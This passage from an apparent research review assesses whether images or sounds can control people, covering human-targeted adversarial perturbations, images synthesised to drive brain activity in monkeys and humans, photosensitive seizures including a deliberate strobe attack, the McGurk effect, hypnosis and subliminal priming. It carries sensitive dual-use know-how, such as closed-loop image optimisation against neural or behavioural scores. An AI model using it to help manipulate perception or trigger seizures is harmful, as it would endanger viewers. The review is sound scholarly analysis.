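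*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes something similar for attacks on a network that processes each picture at several resolutions. Of the attacks that succeeded with changes of at most 8 levels, a fair number also seemed to alter what people saw. This observation is informal, so it is much weaker evidence than a count of volunteers' answers. If it holds up, the networks that are hardest to fool without also fooling people would be the most useful to an attacker.

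Even with the best guide, people needed about twice the perturbation that the models did. Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison with a second copy of the guide, trained separately from a different random start, since it would be unfair to compare people with the very network whose gradients had shaped the pictures. For small changes, the effect on any system is roughly

effect = budget × sensitivity × alignment

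where sensitivity is how strongly the system reacts to the change it is most vulnerable to, and alignment is how closely the guide's chosen direction matches that change, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. People would need twice the budget if they were as sensitive as the second network but the guide's direction matched theirs only half as well. They would also need twice the budget if the direction matched equally well and they were half as sensitive.

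A better model of human vision would let an attacker get the same effect from a smaller change if poor alignment is the cause, but not if people are simply less sensitive. Gaziv and colleagues favour the first explanation and treat their results as a lower bound on what could be found with a better model. That is plausible, because their model is certainly an imperfect copy of human vision, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

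Reznik and colleagues found evidence that alignment is still poor. They tested each of their four main networks on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other volunteers predicted the same choices about 86% of the time. Even when all ten viewers of a picture agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

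This result looks slightly worse than it is because the four scores had to average 50%: on every picture, one network of the pair had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree. A network with human-like boundaries between categories would still have stood out, and none of the four did. On pictures aimed at other networks, the same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

This is compatible with the 60% success of Gaziv and colleagues. A network can be right about which changes make a photograph more cat-like and still be wrong about where the category "cat" ends, particularly for pictures unlike those it was trained on. But such errors limit what an attacker can infer. When a search drives a network to 99% confidence, the attacker can't tell from that figure whether the search has found something that people also see or a flaw in that one network.

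### Fitting the guide to one person

A guide could also improve by learning from the person it targets. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They steered a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, to produce images that one network classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. They expected people to disagree about these images too.

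The researchers recruited 400 people and dropped 154 who failed attention checks, which left 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures, or about six per picture. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four answers in five named one of the two intended digits. Retraining the networks on the whole group's answers raised prediction accuracy by about 20%, and further training on one person's answers added about 5% for that person. The personal version was more accurate than the group version for 241 of the 246 people.

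In a second experiment, 18 people each read about 500 digits in the laboratory so that the researchers could fit a network to each person. They then saw new pictures made for pairs of participants, each meant to make one person see one digit and the other person see a different one. Compared with the first set of pictures, the share on which the pair split between the two intended digits, either way round, rose by about 3%. Among those splits, the share in which each person saw the digit meant for them rose by about 12%.

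The personal networks had evidently learned real differences between individuals from less than an hour or so of button-pressing per person. The gain was modest, and the conditions were favourable. The pictures were ambiguous and did not have to stay close to any original, and personal habits can affect how someone reads a blurred digit that could be a 3 or a 5 far more than how they see a clear photograph of a dog. Wei and colleagues suggest feeding the new answers back into the networks and repeating the process, which might increase the effect, though they have not shown by how much.

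### Guessing what a machine would say

A separate dispute is over whether people can make sense of abstract patterns that researchers evolve until a network labels them "bagel" or "pinwheel" with near certainty. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people guessed the network's labels better than chance, contrary to the usual assumption that they could make nothing of the patterns. In the first experiment, people saw 48 patterns and chose between the network's label and one taken at random from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Seven further tests also gave results above chance, with images including patterns resembling television static, distorted digits, photographs with a small altered patch, and altered three-dimensional objects. In one of these tests, people chose from all 48 labels, and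 88% of them beat chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement than that last figure suggests. With 48 labels and 48 patterns, a person who guesses blindly will match the machine about once, so two matches were enough to count as beating chance. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. The average person matched it on about 10% of the patterns, five times the chance rate of 2%, but none of the 335 people who did the two versions of this test matched it on as many as half.

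They then ran their own experiments with tighter controls. In one, they showed people ten of the patterns with four labels each, choosing wrong labels that might also suit the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. In another experiment, they generated new patterns of static to fool two ordinary networks, and people chose the networks' category no more often than chance. They also tested patterns that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way. When the wrong labels might also suit these patterns, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

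Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to suit the pattern, so agreement with the machine was likely to fall. Their result shows that people used colour and rough shape to rule out bad labels, but that these clues seldom distinguished the machine's answer from other reasonable ones. It doesn't show that the patterns mean nothing to people. Their results with patterns of static fit the finding of Gaziv and colleagues that ordinary networks are poor guides. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise and used an adversarially trained network as the guide, people named the prescribed animal 70% of the time.

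Zhou and Firestone also point out that looking like something is different from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. Volunteers who have to choose from a fixed list cannot express this difference, and an image classifier's output cannot capture it either.

### Are people just reporting what is there?

The same doubt applies to the 60% result. A photograph of a dog that has changed by 20 levels on average may have gained the ears and whiskers of a cat. If so, a person who answers "cat" is correctly describing the altered picture, and the experiment would be more like photo editing than like the attacks on classifiers, in which people still see a dog and only the network misclassifies the picture.

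Much of the evidence supports this objection. Gaziv and colleagues describe the results as combining features that people can recognise. They aimed some pictures at two animals at once, and the search put features of both into the same image. The effect on people was also much the same whether they saw the picture for 100 milliseconds or 800. An error made in haste should fade with a longer look, as it did for Elsayed and colleagues, but we would expect the effect to last if the cat is really there. And the volunteers had to choose the best of nine labels for each picture, so they could not answer that it showed a dog someone had altered.

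The result is still a discovery about human vision, even if everything the search adds is plain to see. The researchers also blended photographs of the target animal into the original, with the same limit on the size of the change. At a norm of 30, which means mixing in a little under a quarter of the second photograph, blending had no measurable effect. It needed a norm of about 47 before even 10% of answers named the target, while the best guide needed 9. The search therefore needs only about a fifth as much change as simple blending to add something people recognise.

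The experiments with changes of 2 levels are much harder to explain this way. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that so small a change is unlikely to turn a picture into a real example of the other category. They found no sign that conspicuous alterations, such as a texture painted into an empty sky, swayed people more than inconspicuous ones. The link with edges suggests that people picked up faint traces of shape, so these alterations may also contain some feature of a cat, though it did not make people call the picture a cat.

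Thus the effects were strong only when people could probably see the changes. With the best guide, though, more than 10% of answers named the prescribed animal once the average change passed about 6 levels. People might easily overlook a change of that size, but Gaziv and colleagues asked their volunteers only which animal they saw, not whether the picture looked altered. None of these experiments got most people to misidentify what was in a clear, faintly changed photograph when viewers had plenty of time.

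### The grade of effect

All of these effects are misperception, the lowest of the five grades, and even that word overstates what the most heavily altered pictures do. Within that grade, the control is quite precise. Gaziv and colleagues could choose any of eight other animals in advance and usually get people to see it, whereas a flash that causes a seizure gives no such choice of effect.

In the two-picture experiments, the alterations biased people's answers about how a picture looked, but nothing those people cared about depended on the answers. To reach the next grade, biased choice, an alteration would have to change which option someone prefers when the options matter to them, such as a candidate or a product. The altered photograph of a politician would be a first step in that direction, but Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether it would work. The volunteers had also agreed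 to press a button for whatever they saw. A picture that changes "dog" to "cat" changes which button they press, but they were willing to press one because of the instructions and the fee.

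## Images built to drive chosen brain activity

A button press shows only the end result of what a picture does to a person. Some neuroscientists measure an earlier stage by recording brain activity, and they design new images to raise or lower that activity in a chosen area, usually to test models of vision. A model may fit familiar photographs well and still capture little about how the brain works. Producing a strange new image and correctly predicting an unusually strong response to it is a much harder test. The technique is also the most direct attempt so far to control brain activity through the eyes.

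### How the method works

Researchers first show an animal or a person many pictures and record the brain's response to each. They then fit an encoding model, which predicts the response from the picture. They cannot record enough data to train such a model from scratch, so they use a network already trained to recognize images and keep its weights fixed. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* explains that this works because when a network performs a visual task about as people do, its units also predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. Its lower layers tend to match earlier visual areas, and its higher layers tend to match later ones.

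In its basic form, the encoding model is a weighted sum:

r̂(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here x is the picture, f₁(x) to fₙ(x) are the strengths of the network's internal features for that picture, and r̂ is the predicted response of one neuron or one patch of brain. The researchers fit only the weights w to the recordings.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, built a model of this kind from the brain responses of people watching two hours of film clips in an fMRI scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons have been active, in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, known as voxels. One reading every two seconds gives about 3,600 readings for each voxel, but the network supplies about 78,000 features. Countless sets of weights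 would therefore fit the recordings perfectly, and most of them would predict new pictures badly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights:

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the features for every reading, y holds the measured responses, I is the identity matrix, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Once they have the weights, the researchers search for the picture with the highest predicted brain response, r̂(x). The search is essentially the targeted attack on a classifier, with r̂(x) in place of the score for a label. Shinkle and Lescroart start from plain grey and take 2,500 steps. The search has no perturbation budget, because the image does not have to resemble any original.

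The search can also exploit the encoding model's mistakes. It moves towards the picture the model rates highest, which may be quite unlike any in the recordings. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this risk in its own method. An image that exploits such mistakes would be an adversarial example against the encoding model and might have no special effect on a brain. A predicted response is therefore a hypothesis until someone shows the image to an animal or a person and measures what happens.

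### Pushing neurons in monkeys

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) reported creating images that pushed the firing of chosen sites in macaque monkeys' brains beyond naturally occurring levels. The sites were in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway. A site is whatever one implanted electrode picks up, which may be more than one neuron.

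In *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded the first two monkeys' responses to 640 naturalistic pictures, fitted the model and made five images for each site. At 41 of the 62 reliable sites, at least one of the five images drew a stronger response than any of the 640 pictures had.

They also tried to raise activity at one site while keeping all its neighbours at their resting level, which would be closer to setting a chosen brain state. This was much harder. For 21 of the 62 sites, the search found no suitable image even in the model, and only 19 sites passed their natural maximum. The neighbours usually quietened, but not completely.

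"Beyond natural levels" here means beyond the strongest response to any of 640 pictures, all of which showed an object from one of eight categories against an unrelated background. A larger and more varied collection might have included a picture that produced a stronger response. The responses are also averages over repeated showings, so they do not show how reliably a single glimpse has the effect. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the V4 recordings, gives 31 to 51 showings per image.

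In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) scored images by a neuron's responses instead of using an encoding model. This was a closed loop, meaning that each new set of images depended on the responses to earlier ones. The researchers began with 40 random grey textures and showed each for a tenth of a second while counting the neuron's spikes with an electrode. They kept the ten highest-scoring images and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the previous set. An image generator turned each list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, so the search changed those numbers rather than individual pixels. A session could run for 250 generations, or about 10,000 showings, in one to three hours.

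They ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys, on sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects and faces. The response to the evolved images rose reliably in 45 experiments. The average gain ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Compared with the best natural pictures tested, the evolved images drew a clearly stronger response in 24 experiments and a clearly weaker one in one. The other 21 showed no clear difference.

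Many of the winning images contained something recognisable. For one neuron that responded most strongly to photographs of monkeys' heads and torsos, the process produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots. At another site, no evolved image drew quite as strong a response as photographs of a person who visited the animals every day, wearing a protective mask and gown.

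How strongly an image drives a neuron depends more on how it differs from the neuron's best image, the one that drives it most, than on how much it differs. In mice, researchers designed images that differed from a neuron's best image but still drove it strongly. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compares these with images that were closer to the best one, pixel by pixel, but differed from it in random directions. The random images drew only about 55% as much response. A linear classifier shows the same pattern in a more extreme form when input changes aligned with its weights are compared with random ones.

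Researchers can also search for images that reduce a neuron's activity. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes searches for the images that most and least excite neurons in V4 and the primary visual cortex. The researchers generated images and also used their models to rank more than a million naturalistic ones, far more than the 640 pictures in the V4 experiment.

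### How small a change is enough?

These experiments tested how much an image can change a neuron's response when the image can look like anything. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested how much a small, deliberate change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can change the response. They developed a way to design these perturbations to target neurons in the primate visual system directly. The neurons were about as sensitive to them as the units of artificial networks trained to resist such perturbations.

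Attackers can still fool those networks fairly often. This counts against both the assumption that biological vision is immune and the idea that copying the brain's visual code would be enough to make a network robust.

People still name clear, faintly altered photographs correctly, even though some neurons are sensitive to such changes. A plausible explanation is that a person's judgement draws on a great many cells, while an attacker who targets one neuron has to change only one response. A change that strongly affects one cell may have little effect on most others, or affect some of them in the opposite direction. If so, the sensitivity of a single neuron would overstate how easily an attacker could change what the whole animal sees. Targeted changes can alter how primates categorise faces and noise patterns, and they can be much smaller than the random noise needed for the same effect,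 but they may still be visible.

### Images tested in human brains

Researchers rarely put electrodes in healthy people's brains, so most human experiments use fMRI. It is safe and covers the whole brain, but each voxel combines the activity of very many neurons over several seconds. An image designed from fMRI data can therefore target a brain region or part of one, but not a particular neuron.

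Shinkle and Lescroart made images to activate each of five visual regions of the brain, including the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, and others that respond more to bodies or scenes. The images for the face area contained recognisable parts of faces, and those for the scene area looked like scenes. In both people whose results they show separately, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images built from the averaged predictions for four people also had the intended effect in a separate group of four, with significant effects in three regions.

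Those responses were measured in the scanner. The researchers also made images for single voxels, but they didn't test these in the scanner and only checked by eye whether the content suited the part of the brain. The results show that an image built for the face area drives it more than an image built for the scene area does. The researchers didn't compare any of their images with the best natural photographs, so we don't know whether the face-area image works better than a good photograph of a face.

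Another program, NeuroGen, finds which of 1,000 object categories activate a brain region most strongly, then refines pictures from those categories. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes its use with people in a scanner. Chen and colleagues, who built a successor to NeuroGen, report that in their earlier work, images tailored to one person sometimes drew stronger responses than images made for the average viewer or for somebody else, but only in some of the higher visual areas.

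The new program can pursue more complicated goals, such as raising activity in the face area while lowering it in an area that responds to places. For that goal, it produced faces against plain backgrounds. Chen and colleagues checked these images, and the others they had generated for visual areas, with a second encoding model that had not guided the search. For most people and regions, this model predicted stronger responses to the generated images than to the best natural photographs. The check helps guard against images that exploit the quirks of one model, but both models learned from the same brain recordings, and the researchers did not show these images to anyone in a scanner.

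Researchers have also used encoding models to choose written sentences that raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. Shinkle and Lescroart suggest extending their method to generate video and text.

### Reaching the amygdala

The visual cortex is far removed from motivation, but Bashivan hoped to influence emotion too. He said in a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2019) that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion might let researchers drive them in ways that relieve disorders such as depression. The amygdala, which helps mark things as threatening or rewarding, is an obvious target for this, and would be for an attacker as well.

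*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images designed to raise the predicted response of the whole amygdala or of one of its parts. The predictions came from an encoding model based on a neural network called EmoNet. The images raised the response the model predicted, but the study did not test them on people's brains.

Chen and colleagues did run that test. They used their models to rank 72,000 photographs by predicted amygdala response, and picked the 65 highest, the 65 lowest and the 65 closest to zero. They then altered the near-zero photographs to make 65 images with high predicted responses and another 65 with low ones. Six people who had not contributed to the models saw all 325 images twice.

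The images optimized upwards drew a clearly stronger amygdala response than the neutral photographs they came from, but not a detectably different one from the 65 best natural photographs (p = 0.870). The images optimized downwards drew a slightly weaker response than the neutral ones, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.088). The researchers averaged the six people's responses before comparing the images, so the main result is better evidence about those images than about how many people would respond the same way.

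Most of the images generated to raise amygdala activity showed human faces with strong expressions, such as smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. The best natural photographs looked similar. So the search produced images of a kind that psychologists already knew activates the amygdala, not a hidden trigger. The images also affected other parts of the brain. Compared with the neutral photographs, both the natural and the generated "high" images changed activity in 63 of 378 brain regions, always in the same direction.

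| Study | Region | Who saw the images | Response compared with the best natural images | What the viewers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues, 2018 report | V4 | 2 monkeys | Stronger at 41 of 62 sites | Look at a dot, for water |
| Ponce and colleagues | Inferior temporal cortex | 6 monkeys | Clearly stronger in 24 of 46 experiments, clearly weaker in 1 | Look at a fixed point |
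| Shinkle and Lescroart | Five visual regions | Small groups of up to 4 people | Not compared | Look at a dot and attend to the images |
| Chen and colleagues | Amygdala | 6 people | No detectable difference | Look at a dot and press a button when an image repeated |
| *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* | Amygdala | Nobody | Not measured | Nothing |

Images built to drive chosen brain activity have outperformed natural images in experiments with electrodes in monkeys' visual areas, but the one human experiment in the table that made the comparison found no advantage. The amygdala may be harder to drive with pictures, fMRI may be too coarse to show a small advantage, or the advantage may shrink when the natural images come from a pool of 72,000 instead of a few hundred. The existing experiments can't separate these explanations. None of the experiments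 reports that an image changed what a viewer wanted or did.

### Why brain activity is not obedience

Seeing a face, even in a photograph, strongly activates the fusiform face area, and people see faces all day without losing control of themselves. If an image activated the area more strongly than any photograph could, it might look vivid or strange, but the viewer would still have to care about what they saw, choose a response and carry it out.

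Knowing a region's overall activity also isn't enough to predict what a person will do. The amygdala responds to pleasant things as well as threatening ones, so the same rise in activity could accompany a wish to approach or a wish to run away. To make a guard unlock a door, an attacker would have to influence something as specific as the decision to turn that key. None of the experiments tried to produce a brain state that specific. They often failed even to raise activity at one site in V4 while holding it steady at neighbouring sites, and those sites only process visual features.

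Activity in a region that helps to value options can also be misleading. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, parts of the orbitofrontal cortex responded more to the generated "high" images than to the natural ones. This region also helps people to recognise objects, and Chen and colleagues suggest that viewers may have needed more effort to make sense of the generated faces, which looked somewhat unnatural. They did not measure whether anyone found the images desirable, so the stronger response does not show that viewers did.

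Sensory activity can change behaviour when the person or animal already has a reason to act on it. Electrically stimulating motion-sensitive cells in a monkey's visual cortex can change which way the monkey reports that a cloud of dots is moving. But the monkey has learned to give one response for each direction, and it wants the reward. The stimulation changes its evidence about the direction, and its training determines how it responds to that evidence. An attacker could exploit this kind of response, for example by making a guard misread a badge, but the guard would be making a mistake about the visitor rather than obeying the attacker.

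An encoding model predicts only how the brain responds to a stimulus. To use one to control what a person does, an attacker would also need a model of how that brain activity leads to action.

A closed loop might avoid the need for either model. Ponce and colleagues did not have to know how a neuron worked, because their procedure needed only a score for each image. In principle, that score could measure a person's behaviour instead of counting spikes. This is more worrying than the amygdala images, because the procedure would optimize directly for behaviour.

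This procedure works only if the early attempts score differently. Even random textures made the monkeys' neurons fire by different amounts, so the procedure could keep the best ten of the first 40 and improve on them. How much someone prefers one product to another can also vary by degrees. But if none of the first 40 clips brings the guard any closer to unlocking the door, they all score zero, and the procedure can't identify which ones to improve on.

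## Sights and sounds that act on people against their will

Some sights and sounds affect people whether or not they agree to it. Doctors and psychologists knew about most of these effects long before anyone optimized an image with a neural network. Flashing lights can cause seizures, and mismatched lip movements can change what a listener hears. Hypnosis and subliminal messages supposedly go further and make people act. Researchers have tested many of these effects on people, so there is some evidence of how strong they are and how precisely anyone can aim them.

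### Photosensitive seizures

In a seizure, large numbers of brain cells fire together abnormally. Flashing light makes many cells in the visual cortex fire in step, and most brains keep this in check. In someone with photosensitive epilepsy, the activity can grow and spread to areas that control movement and consciousness. The reaction varies in severity. Doctors can record abnormal discharges with an EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, and *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* reports that with care they can evoke these discharges repeatedly without causing a convulsion. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* estimates that about 5% of people with epilepsy are prone to seizures from flickering light, and reports that repetitive patterns are also a risk for many patients.

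Estimates for the whole population differ. The case report *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* cites about 1 person in 10,000, rising to 1 in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24. Another, *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, cites 1 in 4,000 for people of all ages. It also cites studies that found an abnormal EEG response to flashing light in 8.9% of normal children and 0.5% of normal men, so this response is much more common than seizures. Both reports describe a patient who had a seizure during an eye test. One of the patients had no history of epilepsy, so susceptible people may not know they are at risk.

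At a rate of 1 in 4,000, an audience of four million young viewers would include about 1,000 people at risk of seizures from flashing images. On 16 December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon with several flashing scenes, which its makers had not meant to be harmful. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. Other accounts say that more than 600 people, mostly children, went to hospital, and that several thousand children were affected in some way.

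On 15 December 2016, a Twitter user sent Kurt Eichenwald, a journalist with epilepsy, a strobing image with the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts". *Cybercrime Roundup* (Chambers, 2017) reports that he had an eight-minute seizure, and that for several weeks afterwards he had trouble speaking and no feeling in his left hand. Police arrested a man the following March. A Texas indictment, quoted in Fortune (2017), listed the tweet and the image among the parts of a "deadly weapon". The sender needed to know that Eichenwald had epilepsy, but did not need a model of his brain.

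Britain and Japan drew up guidelines on flashing images after three British viewers had seizures during a television commercial in 1993 and after the *Pokémon* broadcast. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, requires television companies to keep the risk to photosensitive viewers low. If a broadcaster can't reasonably follow the technical guidance but can justify the flashing images, it should warn viewers at the start. The BBC broke this rule during a live final of the singing contest *The Voice UK*, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines for websites allow no more than three flashes in any one second unless the flashes stay below set thresholds.

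Since 31 January 2024, section 183 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* has also made it a specific offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to send or show someone flashing images electronically, intending to harm a person with epilepsy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The campaign for the law began after trolls flooded an epilepsy charity's online profile with flashing images while Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for it. Zach was unharmed, but the European Audiovisual Observatory says that other people with the condition reported seizures.

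The offence requires intent, so it does not cover a careless manufacturer. Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues (2025), in *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, describe two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had prolonged absence seizures (lapses of awareness) because of a flashing pen popular with children. They argue that current rules don't deal adequately with such products.

### Flinching, nausea and illusions

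Almost everyone has a startle reflex, which makes them flinch at a sudden bang. Charles Darwin once put his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at London Zoo, determined not to move, but he jumped back a yard or two when the snake struck. Fear strengthens the reflex and repetition weakens it, but neither turns it into a different action.

Visually induced motion sickness takes longer to set in. When a scene moves across most of a person's view while their body stays still, signals from the eyes conflict with signals from the balance organs in the inner ear. Many people then start to sweat and feel sick, as some users of virtual reality headsets do. Some people are much more susceptible than others, and a person can usually limit the effect by closing their eyes or taking the headset off. Nausea also makes people want to stop looking, which is a problem for an attacker who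 needs their attention.

Some effects last longer than the stimulus. In 1965, the psychologist Celeste McCollough described an effect that appears after people look for a few minutes at vertical stripes in one colour and horizontal stripes in another. Black and white stripes then look faintly tinted, and the tint depends on which way they run. An ordinary afterimage usually fades within a minute or so, but the McCollough effect can last for hours or days, and sometimes much longer. People cannot switch it off, although it only adds a faint tint to striped patterns.

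Understanding an illusion often doesn't remove it, but it can keep the illusion from determining what someone does. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but that person can rely on the measurement when, for example, cutting two planks to the same length.

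### Misheard speech

Illusions can also change what people hear. In the McGurk effect, watching a speaker's lips form one sound changes how a person hears a different sound played at the same time. If the sound is "baa" and the lips form "vaa", the person may hear "vaa" or "gaa", even if they know about the trick. This probably happens because people normally use lip movements to help them understand speech.

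Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, tested how much everyday language people can be made to mishear by changing the lip movements in a video but not the sound. In a first test with ten people, vowels were hard to disguise, but several consonants were not. They then took 200 common words from old novels and found that 147 contained a sound that might be disguised this way. Twenty new people watched altered videos of half of those 147 words and only listened to the other half. They misheard 10.0% of the words from sound alone and 24.8% with the videos.

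Doctored videos also made people mishear whole sentences, even though context helps a listener work out an unclear word. Guan and Valiant doctored videos of 32 sentences from *Little Women* and recruited 1,306 people online, excluding 112 who ignored the instructions. The rest got 13.4% of the sentences wrong with the original videos and 32.8% with the doctored ones. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary conversation, because Guan and Valiant picked sentences they expected people to mishear.

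People misheard the same sentence in different ways. One person heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates", and another heard "I can't spare sink". Even people who heard a sentence correctly felt much less certain when the lips did not match, so a real victim might ask the speaker to repeat it. An attacker would have more control over how people hear single consonants. People heard "v" as "b" when the lips formed "b", but when the lips formed "v", they could hear the "th" in "thin" as any of four other consonants.

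The doctored videos made sentences such as "Open the door, Amy!" harder to understand. To get past a guard, an attacker would need to make the guard hear an order to open the door when somebody had said something else. Guan and Valiant counted any mishearing as a success and did not test whether they could make people hear a particular sentence. Their own example of a security risk is more realistic. Someone who controls a screen near emergency workers might garble their spoken instructions, which could do serious harm without making anyone obey.

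### Hypnosis

Unlike these other effects, hypnosis seems to offer control over a particular act. In 1939, L. W. Rowland reported that hypnotized people tried to pick up a rattlesnake and threw acid at an assistant. When he asked 42 people who were not hypnotized to pick up the snake, 41 were frightened and refused to go near its box. P. C. Young reported similar results in 1952. But the comparison was unfair, because neither researcher had put as much pressure on the people who were not hypnotized as on those who were.

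In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) repeated Young's procedure with a better comparison. They chose six students who readily entered deep hypnosis and six who had not responded to it at all. They told the second group to try to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotized. The hypnotist, who did not know which students were pretending, asked each student to pick up a highly venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face.

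To prevent injury, the experimenters silently lowered a nearly invisible sheet of glass before the student reached for the snake. The student reached into real acid for the coin, but had to plunge the hand into soapy water immediately afterwards. The experimenters then secretly replaced the acid with a harmless coloured liquid before asking the student to throw it.

Five of the six hypnotized students tried to do every task. The sixth became so upset at the sight of a harmless lizard that the experimenters could not give her the remaining tasks. All six students who were pretending to be hypnotized also tried to do every task.

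The experimenter's attitude made a large difference even without hypnosis or pretence. He told another six students that they were an ordinary comparison group, but behaved as if he expected them to comply. Five attempted both acid tasks, though two of those five refused to touch the snake. With a further six people, he acted as if he expected them to refuse. Three tried to pick up the snake, and only one attempted the acid tasks. University colleagues who saw the tasks informally would not even take the coin out of the acid.

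Most of the people who attempted the tasks said afterwards that they had felt safe because they assumed responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some thought the experimenters had removed the snake's venom or fangs. Others doubted that the acid was real, even as they put their hand into it. Their trust in the experimenters gave them a reason to comply, and that trust was mostly justified. Their behaviour was therefore less reckless than it looked, and it was not proof of mind control.

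People attempted these tasks without being hypnotized, so the tasks can't show whether hypnosis has the power to compel people. Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis could make people behave antisocially. They suspected that no laboratory experiment could settle the question, because participants assume that a scientist will not let anyone come to harm.

Seven years later, Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior*, rejected the popular belief that hypnosis gives the hypnotist a unique form of control. He reviewed legal cases and found none in which hypnosis led to destructive acts without a long, intense relationship that could explain the acts by itself. He also wrote that a stranger cannot hypnotize someone who is unwilling or unaware. These are good reasons to doubt that a video could control a passer-by through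 hypnosis, though they don't show that hypnosis adds nothing to an existing relationship.

Some of the evidence Orne reviewed suggests that hypnosis may make people act against their will. In the 1920s, Young found that hypnotized people could resist a suggestion if they had decided beforehand to resist it, but another researcher reported the opposite in 1940. In a later experiment, some hypnotists persuaded a lawyer to expose himself in what seemed to be a public place, while others failed. The experimenters had secretly arranged for the public to stay away. Orne took this case seriously, but the lawyer had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law, so he too may have assumed that the researchers would protect him.

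In all these experiments, the participants had agreed to take part, and the hypnotist told them in words what to do. Hypnosis can therefore direct people far more specifically than a flashing light can, but much of its effect comes from the instructions, and a controlling image would have to produce that effect by itself. Ofcom still forbids broadcasters to transmit a hypnotist's full verbal routine or show a hypnotist performing straight to camera, which is a sensible precaution because some viewers might willingly follow along.

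### Subliminal messages

Subliminal messages are too brief or faint for people to notice, so they do not need this kind of knowing cooperation. Their reputation comes largely from a hoax. In 1957, the advertising executive James Vicary claimed that he had secretly flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than 50% and Coke sales by 18%. Other researchers could not reproduce his result, and five years later he admitted that his study had been "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*. *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) reports that he never flashed anything on the screen, and cites a review of more than 200 academic papers that found no clear evidence that subliminal messages influence attitudes or behaviour.

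Strahan and colleagues thought a hidden message might still work on someone who already had a reason to act on it. They asked 81 students not to eat or drink for three hours, gave them biscuits to taste, and then let half of them drink water. During a computer task, some students saw the words "thirst" and "dry" for about 16 milliseconds at a time, followed at once by a row of x's to hide them. The others saw neutral words such as "pirate". Another group tried to identify the hidden words and did no better than chance. The students then tasted two very sweet drinks, and those who had seen the thirst words drank more.

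The effect came mainly from the students who had drunk no water, which fits the idea that the message needs an existing desire. But the direct test of whether thirst changed the effect gave p = 0.15, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 15 experiments out of 100 even if thirst made no difference. In a separate comparison planned in advance, thirsty students who saw the thirst words did drink more than the other three groups combined. The evidence that subliminal messages work only on thirsty people is suggestive at best.

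Pictures have produced similar results. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that subliminal smiles made thirsty people pour and drink more, and subliminal frowns made them pour and drink less. Neither changed the mood people reported. A person could be influenced without noticing any change in mood, but these people were already thirsty and had a drink in front of them.

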